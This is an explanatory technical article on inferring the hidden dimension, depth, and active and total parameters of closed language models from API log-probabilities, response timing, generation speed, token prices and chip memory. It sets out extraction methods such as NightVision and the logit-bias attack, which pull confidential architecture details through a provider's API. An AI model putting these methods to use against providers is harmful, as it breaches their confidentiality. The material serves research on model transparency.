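The researchers chose the program's settings using seven open models, then tested it on 32 others with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Four of the 32 were exact, and 12 were within 10%.

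The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Ellis and colleagues suggest that measuring the hidden dimension of these models takes fewer samples because each token passes through only a few experts. But the test included just six such models, and none had a hidden dimension above 2,048, whereas eight of the dense models had one of 4,096, the largest in the test. Narrow models are easier to measure anyway, so the 9% average may be a poor guide to the error for a model like Kimi K3, whose hidden dimension is 7,168.

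The largest errors were between 49% and 64%, all on dense models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, but even after a million samples per prompt the program's limits were 1,655 and 3,077, which excluded the correct value. The weaker directions were not yet distinct from the noise, so the program placed the end of the signal at an earlier bend. Ellis and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B needed more samples. Its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens may have contributed to the error, since OLMo-3-7B has the same hidden dimension but only about 100,000 tokens to find.

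An outsider testing a closed model would not know that this had happened, but could check whether the estimate keeps rising as samples accumulate. If it does, the estimate is better read as a lower limit.

### The cost, and which APIs would allow it

Reaching an error of 30% or less took a median of about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens. At roughly 40 tokens per request, that is 10 billion requests. An account allowed 10,000 requests a minute would need almost two years to send them.

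The requests would cost about $44,000 on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, at 39 input tokens and one output token each, or half that at the discounted rate in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. On GPT-5.4, which costs $2.50 per million input tokens according to *The million token models*, the input alone would cost about $1 million. About 31 of the 40 tokens are the open models' default system prompts (instructions placed before the user's text), so the requests would cost less on an API that adds fewer tokens.

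Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack, with a median of about 50. At the median ratio, the logit-bias attack would cost about $900 on GPT-6 Luna, if the API still allowed it. This comparison understates the gap because it assumes that the logit-bias attack reads the whole vocabulary, one token per request, when a few thousand tokens are enough. For OLMo-2-7B, reading only 4,200 tokens would widen the gap from 33-fold to nearly 800-fold. Some of NightVision's token use is also avoidable, since it used 20,000 prompts even for models with hidden dimensions below 1,000, and Ellis and colleagues think better prompts may exist.

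The NightVision experiments did not include any closed commercial models. Google and Anthropic return no log-probabilities for their current models, so the first part of the method cannot be used on them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 supports log-probabilities and custom temperatures only with reasoning effort set to "none", which is its default.

OpenAI may also hide the probabilities that NightVision needs most. In the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user wrote that the company masks the probability of any sampled token outside the 20 most likely. If it still does, the method fails, because nearly all of the common set consists of such tokens. A poster in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspected that OpenAI also fixes top_p at 0.98 on some models. This would prevent those models from sampling the least likely tokens, which together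 hold 2% of the probability. Those tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so the common set would shrink. OpenAI's documentation doesn't confirm or rule out either claim.

### Timing a long prompt

The second part of NightVision measures how long a model takes to process a long prompt and produce one token, so it needs no additional log-probabilities.

Attention compares each token of the prompt with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the prompt's length. The rest of each layer handles tokens separately, and its work grows only in proportion to the length. On a long enough prompt, attention should therefore take up most of the time. If *L* is the number of layers and *ℓ* the number of tokens in the prompt, Ellis and colleagues model the response time as

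*T* = *βLℓ*²*h* + *α*.

The constant *β* reflects the speed of the hardware and software, and *α* is a fixed delay. Both come from timing open models whose depth and hidden dimension are known. The outsider then times the closed model, inserts the hidden dimension from the first part, and solves for *L*:

*L* = (*T* − *α*) / (*βℓ*²*h*).

Suppose a known model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes 2 seconds to read a prompt, after subtracting *α*, and the closed model takes 3 seconds to read the same prompt. The closed model has 48 layers if its hidden dimension is also 4,096, but 32 if its hidden dimension is 6,144. Timing gives only the product of depth and hidden dimension, so overestimating one leads to underestimating the other.

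The prompts have to be long. Attention overtakes the rest of the model's computation at about 16,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, according to Ellis and colleagues' formula. Granite-3.0-8B, an IBM model, accepts only 4,096 tokens, which is too few to reach that point, and the method estimated its depth very poorly.

For each language model, the researchers chose 24 prompt lengths, sent 100 requests at each, and discarded the roughly half of the lengths that least fit the model of attention-dominated work. They budgeted 10 million tokens for this part, a tiny fraction of what the first part uses, and found that more measurements hardly improved the result for larger models. The remaining error comes mostly from the formula, not from random variation in the timings.

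### How accurate were the depth and parameter estimates?

Once NightVision has a value for the depth, it calculates the parameter count with the formula for a modern dense transformer. The published errors depend on whether the researchers supplied the true hidden dimension or used their own estimate.

| Test | Hidden dimension | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone, 32 models | 23% | – | – |
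| Timing with the true hidden dimension, models of at least 3 billion parameters | Given | About 50% | About 53% |
| Both parts together, larger models | About 40% | About 25% | About 65% |

The last row applies to a closed model, where an outsider has to estimate the hidden dimension. The 53% figure assumes the outsider already knows the hidden dimension and the vocabulary size. The calculation also uses each model's own layer proportions when they are available, which they would not be for a closed model.

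Depth estimates were more accurate with an estimated hidden dimension than with the true one, which seems odd. The two tests averaged different groups of models, which may fully explain this. Errors may also have cancelled. If the timing error alone would halve the calculated depth, using a hidden dimension that is 40% too low would make the depth only 17% too low. The parameter count would still be 70% too low, because it depends on the square of the hidden dimension.

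Some individual results were much better. With the true hidden dimension, the errors in depth and parameter count were about 16% and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 20% and 18% for OLMo-3-7B. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%.

An average error of 50% in depth doesn't show that timing improves on an informed guess. All the dense models of at least 3 billion parameters in Ellis and colleagues' collection have between 28 and 40 layers, so a guess of 36 every time would never have been wrong by more than 29%. Choosing 36 benefits from hindsight, but the depths developers usually choose are public knowledge. Timing could still help with a model of unusual depth.

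Timing can't reveal a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count, even in principle, because the amount of computation in attention doesn't depend on how many experts the model stores. Suppose an outsider learned that Kimi K3 has 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. With Llama's proportions, the formula would give about 64 billion parameters, which is within a factor of two of the model's 104 billion active parameters but far below the 2.8 trillion it stores.

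### Different hardware

Ellis and colleagues timed each model on a single GPU, one request at a time. A commercial provider may split a model across many GPUs, which changes *β*.

To transfer the method between machines, they time a group of models on each one and correct by the ratio of the average speeds. Between Nvidia H200 and A100 processors, the average error stayed at about 50%. But the correction doesn't account for depth, so it works only if the two groups have similar depths on average. If the models on the target machine are all twice as deep as the reference models, the correction makes the machine appear half as fast as it is and halves every depth estimate. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to calibrate on other models from the same provider, whose depths are also secret.

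### Do closed models follow the timing formula?

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI published measurements relevant to this question, although it was studying the cost of long prompts, not model size. It timed two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, with reasoning switched off. It later added newer OpenAI models.

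Response times are noisier on commercial APIs than on a private machine because requests may wait in a queue or go to different servers. Providers can also reuse work from a repeated prompt, which would make the prompt seem faster to process than it is. Epoch AI put a new 16-digit number near the start of every prompt so that the provider could not reuse earlier work on anything after it. The short passage before the number stayed the same and was cached. This reduced the variation between requests, perhaps by sending them to the same servers.

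Epoch AI fitted a curve with both a linear and a quadratic term:

time = constant + *b* × length + *c* × length².

In the table, length is in millions of tokens and time in seconds. The ranges come from a separate fit that limits the influence of unusually slow requests.

| Model | Linear term, *b* | Quadratic term, *c* | 95% range for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
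| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

The time clearly grew quadratically for the OpenAI models and almost linearly for Sonnet 5. The best fit for Opus 5 was also close to linear, but the measurements were too noisy to rule out a quadratic term as large as Terra's.

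NightVision's formula implies that *c* equals *βLh*. If *β* were the same for both models, Sonnet 5's depth times its hidden dimension (*Lh*) would be at most about a sixth of Terra's, and the best estimate would be negative. It is far more likely that Sonnet 5 uses a different kind of attention. Epoch AI infers that full attention, in which each token can draw on all earlier ones, adds much less to Sonnet 5's processing time than to that of the GPT models.

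The open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only a quarter of their layers and linear attention, which takes less compute, in the rest. A *β* calibrated on ordinary transformers would therefore make Kimi K3's 93 layers look like about 23. Ellis and colleagues had the same problem with Qwen3.5 and needed a separate line to fit its timings. They suggest identifying a model's family before estimating its depth, but outsiders have no reference models for a closed model with a private design.

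The formula assumes that attention accounts for most of the time taken, which fits even the OpenAI models poorly. Attention's quadratic term would overtake the linear term only at about 1.1 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, just beyond its maximum prompt length, and at about 1.8 million for GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept prompts that long either.

NightVision's formula has no linear term, so it would still return a plausible depth for these models. Fitting it to Epoch AI's curves for Terra and Sonnet 5, at the eight prompt lengths used for Sonnet 5, gives nearly equal quadratic terms of 13.6 and 13.1. The formula treats Sonnet 5's straight line as part of a curve, and an outsider can't detect this error from the resulting number. Using only the four longest prompts changes the terms to 12.3 and 10.0, so the estimated depth also depends on which lengths the outsider chooses.

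Including a linear term would avoid this error, but *c* would still depend on more than depth and hidden dimension. Between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, *c* fell by 59%. If *β* had stayed the same, the product of depth and hidden dimension would also have fallen by 59%. But the newer model took 77% longer to respond to a 50,000-token prompt, so the drop in *c* is at least as likely to come from a change in its attention or in how OpenAI serves it as from a smaller model.

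## What does generation speed reveal about active parameters?

A customer can measure decode speed by asking for a long answer and counting the tokens that arrive per second. The chips must fetch weights from memory for every new token, so a model that generates text quickly can't be using very many weights for each token.

### Why memory sets the pace

A chip stores a model's weights in memory beside its processor and must move them into the processor to use them. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) for Nvidia's H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the B200.

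The arithmetic is light by comparison, since each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition per token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for a dense model on one chip as

time per token = the larger of *pN*/*B* and 2*Nb*/*C*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *C* the number of operations per second and *b* the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles at once). The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. Both happen in parallel, so the slower one determines the speed.

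The terms are equal when *b* = *pC*/2*B*, which is about 300 requests for an H100 with 8-bit weights. With fewer requests, memory bandwidth is the limit, and adding another request adds almost no time because the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch. In prefill, arithmetic is usually the limit because a single read of the weights serves all the tokens of a prompt.

### From tokens per second to parameters

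If each token takes one pass through the model, the chips can't read more in that time than their bandwidth allows:

weights read per pass ≤ total bandwidth / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter).

Suppose a model runs on eight H200s, stores each parameter in 8 bits (one byte) and produces 100 tokens per second for one user. The chips can read 38.4 TB per second in total, or 384 gigabytes (GB) in the 10 milliseconds that each token takes. They can therefore read at most 384 billion parameters per pass.

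Real systems read less than this. Erdil assumes that chips sustain 75% of their official bandwidth, which lowers the bound to 288 billion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* fits a similar model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an open model, on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips use 30% of their bandwidth and lose a fixed 5 milliseconds on every pass. In the example, this leaves 5 milliseconds for reading, enough for only about 58 billion parameters.

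The gap between theory and practice is just as large in Epoch AI's own example. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. A rack of 72 chips with a combined bandwidth of 576 TB/s could read them in 0.87 milliseconds and so generate about 1,150 tokens per second. With the fitted losses, a pass takes 7.9 milliseconds and the speed falls to about 127 tokens per second. An outsider who observed that speed and knew the rack and the precision would calculate an upper bound of about 9 trillion parameters, nine times the true total.

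### What moves the answer

An outsider usually doesn't know the hardware or the software. The table changes one assumption at a time in the example with eight H200s, keeping the speed at 100 tokens per second and assuming the full official bandwidth.

| Assumption | Most parameters read per pass (billions) |
|---|---|
| Eight H200s, 8-bit weights | 384 |
| 16 H200s | 768 |
| 4-bit weights | 768 |
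| Speculative decoding, three tokens per pass | 1,152 |
| Delays between chips in an 80-layer model | 224 |
| Eight requests with 100,000 tokens of context each | 96 |
| Eight H100s | 268 |
| Eight B200s | 640 |

**Speculative decoding** breaks the assumption that each token takes one pass through the model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first rejection and replaces the rejected one. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a four-token draft yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 2.95 tokens per pass. Epoch AI puts the gain from the best current implementations at about a factor of three and thinks most major providers probably use the technique.

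The gain also depends on the text. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, depending on the models and the prompt. With drafts of four tokens, those rates give 2.5 to 3.4 tokens per pass. A model may therefore appear a third faster on predictable text than on surprising text.

**Delays between chips** arise because a provider splits each layer's matrices across several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next step. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. By his figures for a machine with eight H100s, each exchange takes about 9 microseconds, plus 4 microseconds to start the computation. These delays would take up about 4.2 of an 80-layer model's 10 milliseconds, however small its layers were.

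**Cached context** also takes up bandwidth. To produce each token, the chips read the stored results for all earlier tokens, separately for each request. In Mistral Large 2, an open dense model with 123 billion parameters, these results take about 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens. The weights take 244 GB at 16 bits, so when the chips serve seven or more such requests at once, they read more cached context than weights. Newer designs store less, with DeepSeek-V3 needing about 60 kilobytes per token.

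**Precision** affects the bound more than it affects the real speed. Halving the bytes per weight doubles the bound. But in Erdil's simulation of Llama 3 70B, the speed at the best trade-off between speed and cost rose only from 83 tokens per second at 16 bits to 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits, because the delays between chips don't shrink with the weights.

### Why experts and batches blur the count

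When a mixture-of-experts model processes a single request, the chips read only its active parameters. When many requests share a pass, their tokens go to different experts, and the chips must read every expert that receives at least one token.

Let *s* be the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. If tokens choose experts independently and evenly, the chance that none of *b* tokens uses a given expert is (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ. Erdil therefore gives the expected share of experts read as

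1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ.

Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so *s* is 56. Its published totals imply about 2,745 billion parameters in the 896 experts and 55 billion in the parts that every token uses.

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Parameters read per pass (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 104 |
| 10 | 16% | 508 |
| 50 | 59% | 1,685 |
| 100 | 84% | 2,347 |
| 200 | 97% | 2,725 |

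The chips read the 104 billion active parameters for one request, but nearly all 2.8 trillion for a batch of 200. Speculative decoding has a similar effect because the large model checks several tokens per request, and each token may use different experts. Some experts are used more often than others, so a batch probably reads somewhat fewer of them than the formula predicts.

Providers have a strong reason to run large batches. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), which reports its own measurements on two other kinds of hardware, describes an earlier test in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. A commercial model's speed may therefore depend more on its total parameters than on its active ones.

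The bound on active parameters still holds because every pass reads at least the weights that one token needs. An outsider can use the same number as a bound on total parameters only if they know the batch was large enough to use all the experts.

### The trade-off between speed and cost

Providers can serve a model faster by spreading it over more chips and running smaller batches, but this makes each token more expensive. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, modeled this tradeoff.

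The program takes as inputs the model's architecture, precision and context length, along with each chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, rental price and communication speed. It tries different batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the work, and finds the fastest setup at each cost per token. The resulting curve shows the extra cost of each increase in speed.

Delays between chips shape much of this curve. Without them, a provider could in principle keep quadrupling the speed for every doubling of the cost. With them, adding chips eventually makes the model slower. In a simplified version of the calculation, the shortest possible time per token for a large dense model is roughly

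3 × (*Lrt*)^(2/3) × (*pN*/*B*)^(1/3),

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer and *t* the delay for one hop between chips. Doubling the bandwidth therefore raises the top speed by only about 26%. Depth matters more than width, so two dense models with equal parameter counts can have different top speeds.

Erdil then assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly does in the Chinchilla models. The time per token becomes proportional to *N*^(1/6) × *N*^(1/3), which is the square root of *N*, so a dense model with four times as many parameters should generate tokens at half the speed.

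This rule fits the available measurements well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones. In 2024, the fastest host using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. From these speeds and the smaller model's size, the rule gives an estimate of 57 billion parameters for the larger model, which is 19% too low.

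That is a favourable case, with two dense models from one family on one host. Erdil's full simulation gives less encouraging results for models of different kinds. The next table lists the setups that the simulation picks as best for customers who value speed, using H100s and speculative decoding. (Erdil's text and table caption disagree on how strongly these customers value speed.)

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Tokens per second | Chips | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
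|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 70 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 405 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 671 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4, 16-bit | About 1,800 (unofficial) | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 run at the same speed, although GPT-4 is thought to have more than four times as many parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is slightly faster than Llama 3 70B, even though it has almost ten times as many parameters. Mixture-of-experts models can run on many more chips in this simulation, which makes up for the time spent reading the extra parameters from memory.

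### Newer chips and the Inference Performance Index

Erdil's figures are for the H100, and hardware has changed a lot since. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents' work on this index, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times faster.

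The Index measures how much work a chip can do for all its users together, so it doesn't change the memory-bandwidth bound, and a 25-fold gain in capacity doesn't make each answer 25 times faster. The Index does make the hardware harder to guess. Knowing the type of chip is not enough, because chips of the same generation have about 1.9 times as much capacity each when the provider connects them in groups of 72 instead of eight.

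Calibrations also go out of date quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over the same period. If an outsider compares a closed model's speed in late 2026 with an open model's speed from 2024, much of the difference may come from newer chips and better software.

### How fast does one open model run?

Different companies serve the same open models, which makes it possible to test the method. In 2024, the fastest host of Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens per second, and Groq, which designs its own chips, was generally two to three times faster. Erdil's square-root rule, calibrated on Llama 3 8B running on Nvidia chips, would give an estimate of 6 to 14 billion parameters from Groq's speed, though the model has 70 billion. These figures cover only the fastest hosts, so the full range of speeds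 was wider.

Groq's chips have up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth each, about 24 times as much as an H100, but their speed advantage was only two- to threefold. This supports Erdil's conclusion that delays between chips matter more than bandwidth for short prompts.

NVIDIA (2026) reports more recent figures for Kimi K3 on two of its systems, using MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark that measures speed through an API. A system with 48 GB300 chips gave each user 56.2 tokens per second while handling 48 requests at once. A system with 32 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation gave each user 50.4 tokens per second while handling 1,024. If each system ran its requests as one batch, the first would have read about 58% of the experts on each pass and the second nearly all of them. A customer could not infer this from the two speeds, which differ by only about 10%.

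Load can also change the speed of a single type of system. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Vera Rubin system delivered 160.9 tokens per second per user with five simultaneous requests but 31.9 with 1,536. Each figure is the total output divided by the number of requests, so it includes time spent waiting for the first token. At the higher load, that wait exceeded nine seconds for one request in ten.

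The table applies the example's assumptions, eight H200s with 8-bit weights, to the speeds of two open models. The DeepSeek figure is an operating point from another benchmark that NVIDIA ran on Vera Rubin.

| Model | Tokens per second | Calculated bound (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 48 requests | 56.2 | 683 | 104 | 2,800 |
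| Kimi K3, 1,024 requests | 50.4 | 762 | 104 | 2,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 160 | 240 | 49 | 1,600 |

All three bounds are five to seven times the true active count but far below the true total. A limit of 240 billion on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total parameters would be too low by nearly a factor of seven. The bounds on active parameters hold even though the assumed hardware was wrong, but this is partly luck, since faster hardware could have pushed a bound below the active count.

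### Measuring speed well

The fastest speed an outsider observes is the most useful because it is closest to what the hardware can do. Queues and large batches slow a model down, which only loosens the bound on active parameters. The outsider should therefore repeat the test at different times of day and keep the best sustained result. OpenAI's standard and fast modes need separate calculations, because a provider may run the same weights on a different setup for customers who pay more.

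A short prompt keeps the cached context small only for the outsider's own request. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that long-context work by agents now dominates the traffic on commercial systems. A short test prompt may therefore share a batch with many long ones, whose cached contexts slow every request in the batch.

The answer should be long enough to average out irregular network delays, and timing should start at its first token to exclude prefill. Requesting text that a small model would predict badly also helps, because this reduces the gain from speculative decoding.

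Hidden reasoning can cause a much larger error. Suppose a model produces 2,000 hidden tokens and 500 visible ones in 25 seconds. Dividing only the visible tokens by the total time gives 20 tokens per second and a bound of 1,920 billion parameters for eight H200s. Counting all 2,500 gives 100 tokens per second and a bound of 384 billion. If the API reports the number of reasoning tokens, the outsider can include them. If not, the outsider can time only the visible answer, or turn reasoning off where the API allows it.

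### A bound or an estimate?

Even a perfect measurement of speed is compatible with a wide range of active parameter counts. At 100 tokens per second, eight H200s with 8-bit weights, no speculative decoding and Epoch AI's fitted losses could read about 58 billion parameters per pass. With the same losses, a rack of 72 chips with 576 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, 4-bit weights and three tokens per pass could read about 8.6 trillion. The second figure is about 150 times the first, and both setups are realistic in 2026.

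Generation speed gives an upper bound on active parameters only if an outsider can put limits on the hardware, the precision and the number of tokens generated per forward pass. For a large commercial provider, the limits an outsider can safely assume are so loose that the bound rules out almost nothing. The bound is more informative for a small host whose machine is known.

An estimate needs a reference model with a similar design, running on the same hardware under a similar load. A host that serves several open models can provide these references for an unknown model on the same platform. OpenAI and Anthropic offer no such references, so a customer can at best compare one of their models with another. If a newer model is twice as fast as an older one, it may be smaller, or it may run on better chips.

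Cost can distinguish some models that generate tokens at the same speed. In Erdil's simulation, GPT-4 costs about 3.5 times as much per token as Llama 3.1 405B at the same speed. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, therefore used prices as well as speeds to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

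## What does the price of a token reveal about model size?

A larger model uses more chip time per token, so it costs more to serve, and the provider has to charge more to cover its costs. Prices are the easiest evidence to collect because providers publish them. But a price also depends on how efficiently the provider runs its chips, what the chips cost, how often they sit idle and how much profit the provider takes. Outsiders have to guess most of these.

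### From chip-hours to a price

Let *H* be the cost of running one chip for an hour, *T* the number of tokens per second it produces for all its users together, *u* the share of the time it is busy, and *m* the gross margin (the share of the price left after the cost of serving). Then

price per million tokens = 1,000,000 × *H* / [3,600 × *T* × *u* × (1 − *m*)].

A chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about $0.83 per million. Suppose customers pay $10 per million, 12 times that cost. If the chip is busy half the time, the cost doubles to $1.67, and a 70% margin brings the price to $5.56. The remaining factor of 1.8 could mean that the model is larger than assumed, so that the chip produces only 556 tokens per second. With an 85% margin, however, the estimated price would be $11.11, which would suggest that the model is slightly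 smaller than assumed.

Turning *T* into a parameter count is simplest for input tokens, because arithmetic usually limits prefill, at about two operations per active parameter. If *C* is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, *v* the share of them it achieves in practice and *P* the price per million input tokens, a provider that doesn't sell at a loss must have

active parameters ≤ 0.0018 × *vCP* / *H*.

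This bound assumes no idle time and no profit, and ignores the work of attention. Allowing for any of these would lower it.

Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves 60% of that and costs $3.30 an hour, Opus 4.8 has at most 8.2 trillion active parameters. That is about 80 times as many as Kimi K3 has, so the bound excludes very little.

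Output prices are harder to convert, because the cost of decode depends on the same unknowns as its speed.

### Testing price on models of known size

Open models make a good test because any company can host them, which tends to keep margins thin. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) checks simulated serving costs against the prices of open Chinese models on OpenRouter.

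In June 2025, DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, cost $0.55 per million input tokens. At that price, assuming H100 chips at $3 an hour and 60% efficiency, the formula gives an upper bound of about 400 billion active parameters, nearly 11 times the true number.

Profit isn't the only reason for such errors. Erdil's simulation of serving costs includes no profit margin, so it shows how well cost alone tracks size. The next table uses Llama 3 70B as the reference and assumes that size is proportional to cost.

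| Model | Simulated cost per million tokens | Size implied by cost (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | $0.27 | Reference | 70 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $1.31 | 340 | 405 | 405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $1.10 | 285 | 37 | 671 |

The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is only 16% too low, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, is less than half its total parameter count and almost eight times its active count. Even if a provider sold tokens at cost, outsiders could therefore get a usable estimate from the price only if they knew that the model resembled the reference model. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the result was closer to the total or the active count.

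### The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Erdil published these estimates in December 2024, when both models were among the leading ones. The table lists the prices and speeds behind the estimates.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second per user | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – | 1.8 trillion (unofficial) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 | – |
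| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | $10 | 100–150 | About 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 | About 400 billion |

GPT-4o was both cheaper and faster than its predecessors. Because providers can trade speed for cost, this combination is better evidence of a small model than a low price or a high speed alone. Open models also make a small GPT-4o plausible. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, with 70 and 123 billion parameters, scored better overall than the original GPT-4.

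To estimate the size, Erdil simulated GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down versions of it on H200 chips at $3 an hour, and calculated how fast each could run at each cost. A model that comfortably exceeded 100 tokens per second and left room for a markup was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

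The calculation assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI never published and for which Erdil's article gives no source. An error in this figure may matter less than it seems, because the simulated speeds and costs depend on the absolute size of each scaled-down model. If GPT-4 had 900 billion parameters, a model with 225 billion would be a quarter of its size instead of an eighth, but would run about as fast. An error in GPT-4's assumed design would matter more, because the scaled-down versions presumably keep its ratio of total to active parameters. If GPT-4o has a higher ratio, it could have well over 200 billion parameters in total at a similar speed and cost.

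The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has weaker support. Erdil thought a very well optimised setup might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money, so price and speed alone allowed for up to 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil lowered this to about 400 billion by assuming that Anthropic charged a large markup and noting that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

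The assumption about the markup was risky in 2024. The investor Tunguz puts Anthropic's gross margin that year at −94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue. A company can lose money overall and still profit on its API, but an outsider can't assume that it does.

### Price cuts without a smaller model

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens to $2 and $8. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), the announcement on OpenAI's forum, credited improvements to the software that serves the model and described the result as "Same exact model—just cheaper".

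Willison (2025) noted that, after a price cut, o3 cost the same as GPT-4.1 and slightly less than GPT-4o. The day before, o3's output price had been four times GPT-4o's. Ranking models' sizes by price would therefore have placed o3 above GPT-4o one day and below it the next.

Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied that the company had reduced the precision of the weights or substituted a smaller model. In a comment that Willison quoted, he wrote: "Not quantized. Weights are the same." Sanders added that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name, with chatgpt-4o-latest as a declared exception. These are the company's own statements, but they are specific, and making a false one to business customers would have been a serious risk. OpenAI did not say that its costs had fallen by 80%, so part of the price cut may have come out of its margin.

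Anthropic's price cut between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret because the model also changed. The price fell by two thirds, from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 outperformed its predecessor, and lists the new model's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Some outside analysts infer from the lower price and faster text generation that Opus 4.5 is much smaller. Others think Anthropic may have kept the model about the same size and moved it to newer machines with more memory. Either change would make the model cheaper and faster, so price and speed aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

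Other changes since then have also separated price from size:

- Opus 4.8 costs twice as much in fast mode as in standard mode. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, fast mode cost six times as much, although the standard price was the same for all three.
- The headline price of Opus stayed at $5 and $25 from version 4.5 to 4.8, but a new tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens, as Spheron's *Claude Opus 4.8 API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs (2026)* (2026) points out. Customers therefore pay more for the same text at the same price per token.
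- In June 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported that internal optimisations had cut OpenAI's cost of running models by more than half.

After a change like OpenAI's, an outsider who still used the old throughput in the formula would attribute any resulting price cut to a smaller model.

### From chip memory to total parameters

Some forecasters estimate a model's total parameter count from the memory of the machines its provider uses, then check the estimate against prices.

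Chips within one server or rack exchange data much faster than chips in different racks. A provider therefore prefers to fit a whole model into one server or rack, with room left for users' cached context. Larger batches save less once the cached context takes up more memory than the weights, so a common rule of thumb is to give the weights at most half the memory.

| Group of chips | Memory (terabytes) | Total parameters at 8 bits (trillions) | At 4 bits (trillions) |
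|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 1.1 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
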